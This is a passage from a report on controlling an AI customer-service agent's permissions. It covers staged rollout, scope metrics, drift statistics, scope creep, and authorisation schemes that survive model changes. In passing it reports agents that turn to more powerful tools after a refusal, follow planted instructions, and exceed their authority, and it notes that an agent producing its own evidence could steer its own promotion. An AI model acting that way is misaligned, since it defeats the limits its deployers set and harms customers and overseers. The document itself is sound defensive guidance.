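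Log-only testing doesn't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because nothing is refused. An agent that is refused may give up or, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, turn to a more powerful tool. The shop will see this behaviour only in the second stage. If it causes trouble, the shop can return the policy to log-only mode while someone fixes it.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that also starts new controls in this way. The gateway's interface distinguishes the saved version of a rule from the one in force, so administrators know when a change has taken effect. A new limit counts usage from before someone switched it on, so it can block work immediately. If the shop switched on its $500 daily refund cap at 4 p.m., after paying $480 in refunds, a customer then owed $30 would have to wait.

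### Measuring whether the scope is right

The shop should track several numbers, because no single one shows whether a scope is right. The values below are for {a, b, c, d, e}, with credentials that expire after a three-minute ticket.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over-grants | average weight the agent holds but the task doesn't need | 4.2 |
| Under-grants | share of tasks that lack a permission they need | 2.5% |
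| Escalations per task | requests to a person, divided by tasks | 0.02 |
| Approval time | average wait; median reading time | 4 hours; 33 seconds |
| Exposure per task | weight held, multiplied by minutes | 27 |

One-hour credentials would raise exposure from 27 to 540 without changing the scope. But faults in the weights carry over to the measure, so the shop should also track the worst loss an attacker could cause, which is currently $500.

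Escalations are easy to count, but they aren't the same as under-grants, so someone has to label a sample of requests to find out how many were necessary. Approval time includes both waiting and reading. A shorter wait is good, but a shorter reading time may mean that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests.

Many security products and papers emphasise the share of attacks they stop. That share is a poor measure by itself, since removing all of an agent's permissions would stop every attack but also leave it unable to answer tickets. Even a defence that scores well can cost more than it saves when attacks are rare. Agent-Sentry, for example, stopped 4.9% of harmless runs in its tests. If the shop had the same rate and one attack in 10,000 tickets, it would refuse about 490 honest tickets for each attack. At $30 per refusal, that costs $14,700 per attack. This is a reasonable price if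 each attack would cause a $50,000 leak and the defence stops most of them, but not if each attack is a $500 refund fraud.

### A drift check on the shop's numbers

The shop expects five tickets in 200 to fall outside the scope: four exports, which go to a person, and one deletion, which the gateway refuses. For this check, it counts both as escalations. Suppose the next 200 tickets produce 14. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when many tasks each have a small, independent chance of an escalation. With an expected count of five,

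P(14 or more) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ᵏ / *k*! ≈ 0.0007

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 13. Chance alone would produce so many in only about one batch in 1,400.

This overstates the evidence, because the expected five is itself an estimate from 200 tickets. If the true rate were the same in both batches, each of the 19 escalations would be equally likely to fall in either one, and the chance of 14 or more falling in the second would be about 3%. That justifies an afternoon's investigation, but it doesn't prove that anything has changed.

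For routine use, the shop can investigate as soon as a batch reaches ten escalations, without waiting for the batch to end. If the true rate stayed at five per batch, about 3% of batches would still reach ten, or one every eight years at 800 tickets a year. But if the true rate doubled, 46% of batches would have fewer than ten, so a batch below the threshold is only weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen.

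A reviewer should first check whether the tasks needed the permissions. Suppose 13 of the 14 escalations were for exports, and nine of those came on two days when the order database kept timing out. Retrying the lookup would have answered those nine questions. Customers needed only the other four exports and one deletion, as expected, so the shop should fix how the agent handles timeouts and leave the scope unchanged.

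Other patterns call for different responses.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations begin on the day of a model or tool update | changed agent behaviour | return to the old version and replay the tickets |
| Many unrelated customers ask for the same thing | new demand | apply the test for widening |
| Several new accounts use similar wording | an attack | check the accounts and leave the scope as it is |
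| All the requests concern one delivery or one customer | a single event | count it once and recalculate |

### Why a scope tends to grow

A missing permission causes an error and annoys the clerk, but people don't notice an unused one, so the easiest response to each error is to add a permission. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after access errors without checking whether the access was legitimate, because such grants accumulate and nobody revokes them.

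Suppose one ticket in every 200 needs a permission that no earlier ticket needed, and the shop adds each of these permissions, which have a weight of 3. After two years, the agent would have 13 permissions instead of five, and their total weight would rise from 9 to 33. The number of pairs that might be dangerous together would grow from 10 to 78. Someone who reviewed each addition alone might never examine most of those pairs.

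### Widening and narrowing

The shop should therefore be slower to widen the scope than to narrow it. Under a recurrence test, it adds a permission only if a set share of the last *n* tasks needed it, so that a few unusual tickets don't change the scope. At the earlier value of *p* = 5, a permission of weight 2 is worth granting when more than 10 of 200 tickets need it, and one of weight 3 when more than 15 do. Even if all 14 escalations in the drift check had been necessary exports, f would have failed this test.

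A permission can still cross the threshold by chance. If 4% of tickets truly need a permission of weight 2, a batch of 200 will contain more than 10 of them about 18% of the time. Requiring the same result in two successive batches reduces that to about 3%, but adds another three months of escalations. The count should include only requests that a person has judged necessary, and should count each customer once to limit the effect of planted tickets.

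Even after the test is passed, the permission's owner should decide whether to widen the scope. For exports, the owner might be whoever is responsible for customer data, since Scott notes that security teams often don't know whether a dataset suits a business task. The owner should also repeat the worst-loss calculation, which would still require approval for f no matter how many customers wanted exports. If the owner agrees to widen the scope, the new permission can go through the same stages as the original rollout and expire after a year unless someone renews it.

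The system can remove a permission automatically after it has gone unused for a set period, because a mistaken removal causes only an escalation or two. The period should depend on how often tasks need the permission. A permission that one task in 100 needs has a 13% chance of going unused for 200 tasks and a 5% chance of going unused for 300. AWS recommends a review every quarter, and the shop handles about 200 tickets in that time. A quarter is long enough for refunds but rather short for rare tasks.

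The gateway should move a removed permission to the set that needs approval, so the agent can still get it for a particular ticket. If the need returns, the owner can restore it after one successful batch instead of two. The owner should exempt from automatic removal any seasonal or emergency permissions, such as permission to stop a parcel on its way to a thief.

### Why a new model reopens the question

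When the shop changes the model, the customer evidence it used to choose the scope is still useful, but its evidence about how the agent behaves is less likely to carry over. A new version may use different tools for the same ticket, keep trying longer after a refusal or follow planted instructions more readily. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority.

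Before switching model versions, the shop should replay its stored tickets in a test copy of its systems and look for unnecessary calls and attempts to get around refusals. By the earlier calculation, 59 refund tickets without a fault would rule out a fault rate above 5% at 95% confidence. If too few tests are ready, the agent can start by needing approval for refunds and regain permission to issue them without approval later. The shop should also specify the exact model version in its settings, so that a supplier's update can't replace the tested model unnoticed.

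In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (July 2026), Zhang and Zhang ask when an old authorisation should survive such changes. Their answer also covers agents that change themselves by saving memories, learning skills or creating sub-agents. Each grant sets a *ceiling*, *B*, which contains every effect the agent could ever have under it, and a *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change the grant survives. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be harmless.

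Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink freely but can grow only if specified evidence supports it. At time *t*, it is

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ(proposed) ∩ *B*

An agent with a good record could therefore earn a higher refund limit, up to the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang object to letting good performance raise the ceiling itself. A thousand correct refunds don't show how the agent will respond to a planted instruction. If the agent can produce its own evidence, it would also partly control its own promotion, and only *B* would provide a security guarantee.

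They list six kinds of change to watch: the model or its instructions, the tools, delegation, the phase of the task, the sources the agent trusts, and the enforcement system. The phase of the task is easy to miss. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to releasing it can cause much more harm, even if its model and tools stay the same. A system that only compared tool lists wouldn't detect this change. But suspending the grant after every change would interrupt the agent whenever it saved a memory.

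Their theorem guarantees that no protected effect goes beyond the ceilings users have set. For each action *a*, the proof is a short chain:

actual effects of *a* ⊆ requested effects of *a* ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

The theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy. Every protected effect must pass through the monitor, the request must cover everything the action does, sub-agents must stay within the same ceilings, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. A tool with a hidden database password violates the first assumption because it can act on the database without going through the monitor. The theorem also does not rule out a data leak made up of effects that are each within the ceiling, so the shop would still need its ban on c and f.

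Zhang and Zhang haven't tested the scheme. They propose replaying tasks after controlled changes and measuring how often old grants persist, later actions have effects outside the original set, harmless changes suspend a grant, and users have to authorise the agent again. The third and fourth measures matter because a system that suspended every grant after every update would do very well on the first two.

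*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) ties an agent's authority more closely to the evidence supporting it. The paper separates whether evidence is *valid* from whether it *applies* now. For example, a test of the shop's old model is still a valid record of that model but may not apply to the new one. Evidence that is both valid and applicable supports claims about the agent, and the organisation's policy uses those claims to set permissions and limits below a fixed ceiling.

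Whenever the agent's authority changes, the system gives that authority a new version number, called an *epoch*. Each approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved, and the gateway rejects the action if that epoch is out of date. For example, if the shop's agent queues an approved $50 refund and the shop lowers the limit to $20 before the payment goes out, the gateway rejects the refund and the agent has to ask for a new decision.

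Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated trading agent:

- When market conditions moved outside those in the agent's evaluation, its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost live trading. Both returned when conditions did.
- Replacing the model also reduced its authority, though Shajari doesn't report the new limits.
- A change to the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect.
- The gateway rejected an action with an old epoch before it reached the simulated broker.

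These results show that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses, because Shajari supplied the scenarios and specified in advance which evidence depended on which conditions. The system can't respond to a change it doesn't detect. A real broker could also carry out an order just after the agent's authority changed, unless the broker checked the epoch too. Both guarantees require control over the last step before an action takes effect. The shop controls that step in its own order system but may not control it at its payment company.

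### Guidance from providers and from NIST

AWS gives much more specific advice than NIST on choosing a scope. It tells deployers to start with no permissions, generate policies from access logs and set a permission ceiling that holds even if someone changes the agent's policy. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). AWS's method doesn't settle that question, since access logs include unnecessary calls and provide little information about new tasks.

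NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. An organisation that needs a credential lifetime or a review interval today will therefore probably use a provider's figure.

Providers have a commercial interest in how agents' permissions are managed. Most of AWS's recommended steps involve an AWS product, and it promises consistent enforcement only for actions that pass through its gateway. Microsoft, which published the earlier 1% figure for cloud permissions, has a similar interest. Shajari lists Microsoft Execution Containers, which run software in isolation under a set policy, as one possible way to enforce an agent's limits. Isolation can restrict access to files and network connections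 that a tool-call gateway doesn't cover, but it can't check whether a refund is for the right customer.

A buyer can test any of these products with a demonstration that Scott suggests. The vendor gives a properly authorised agent a task, has it request data the task doesn't need, and shows whether the system blocks the request or only reports it afterwards.
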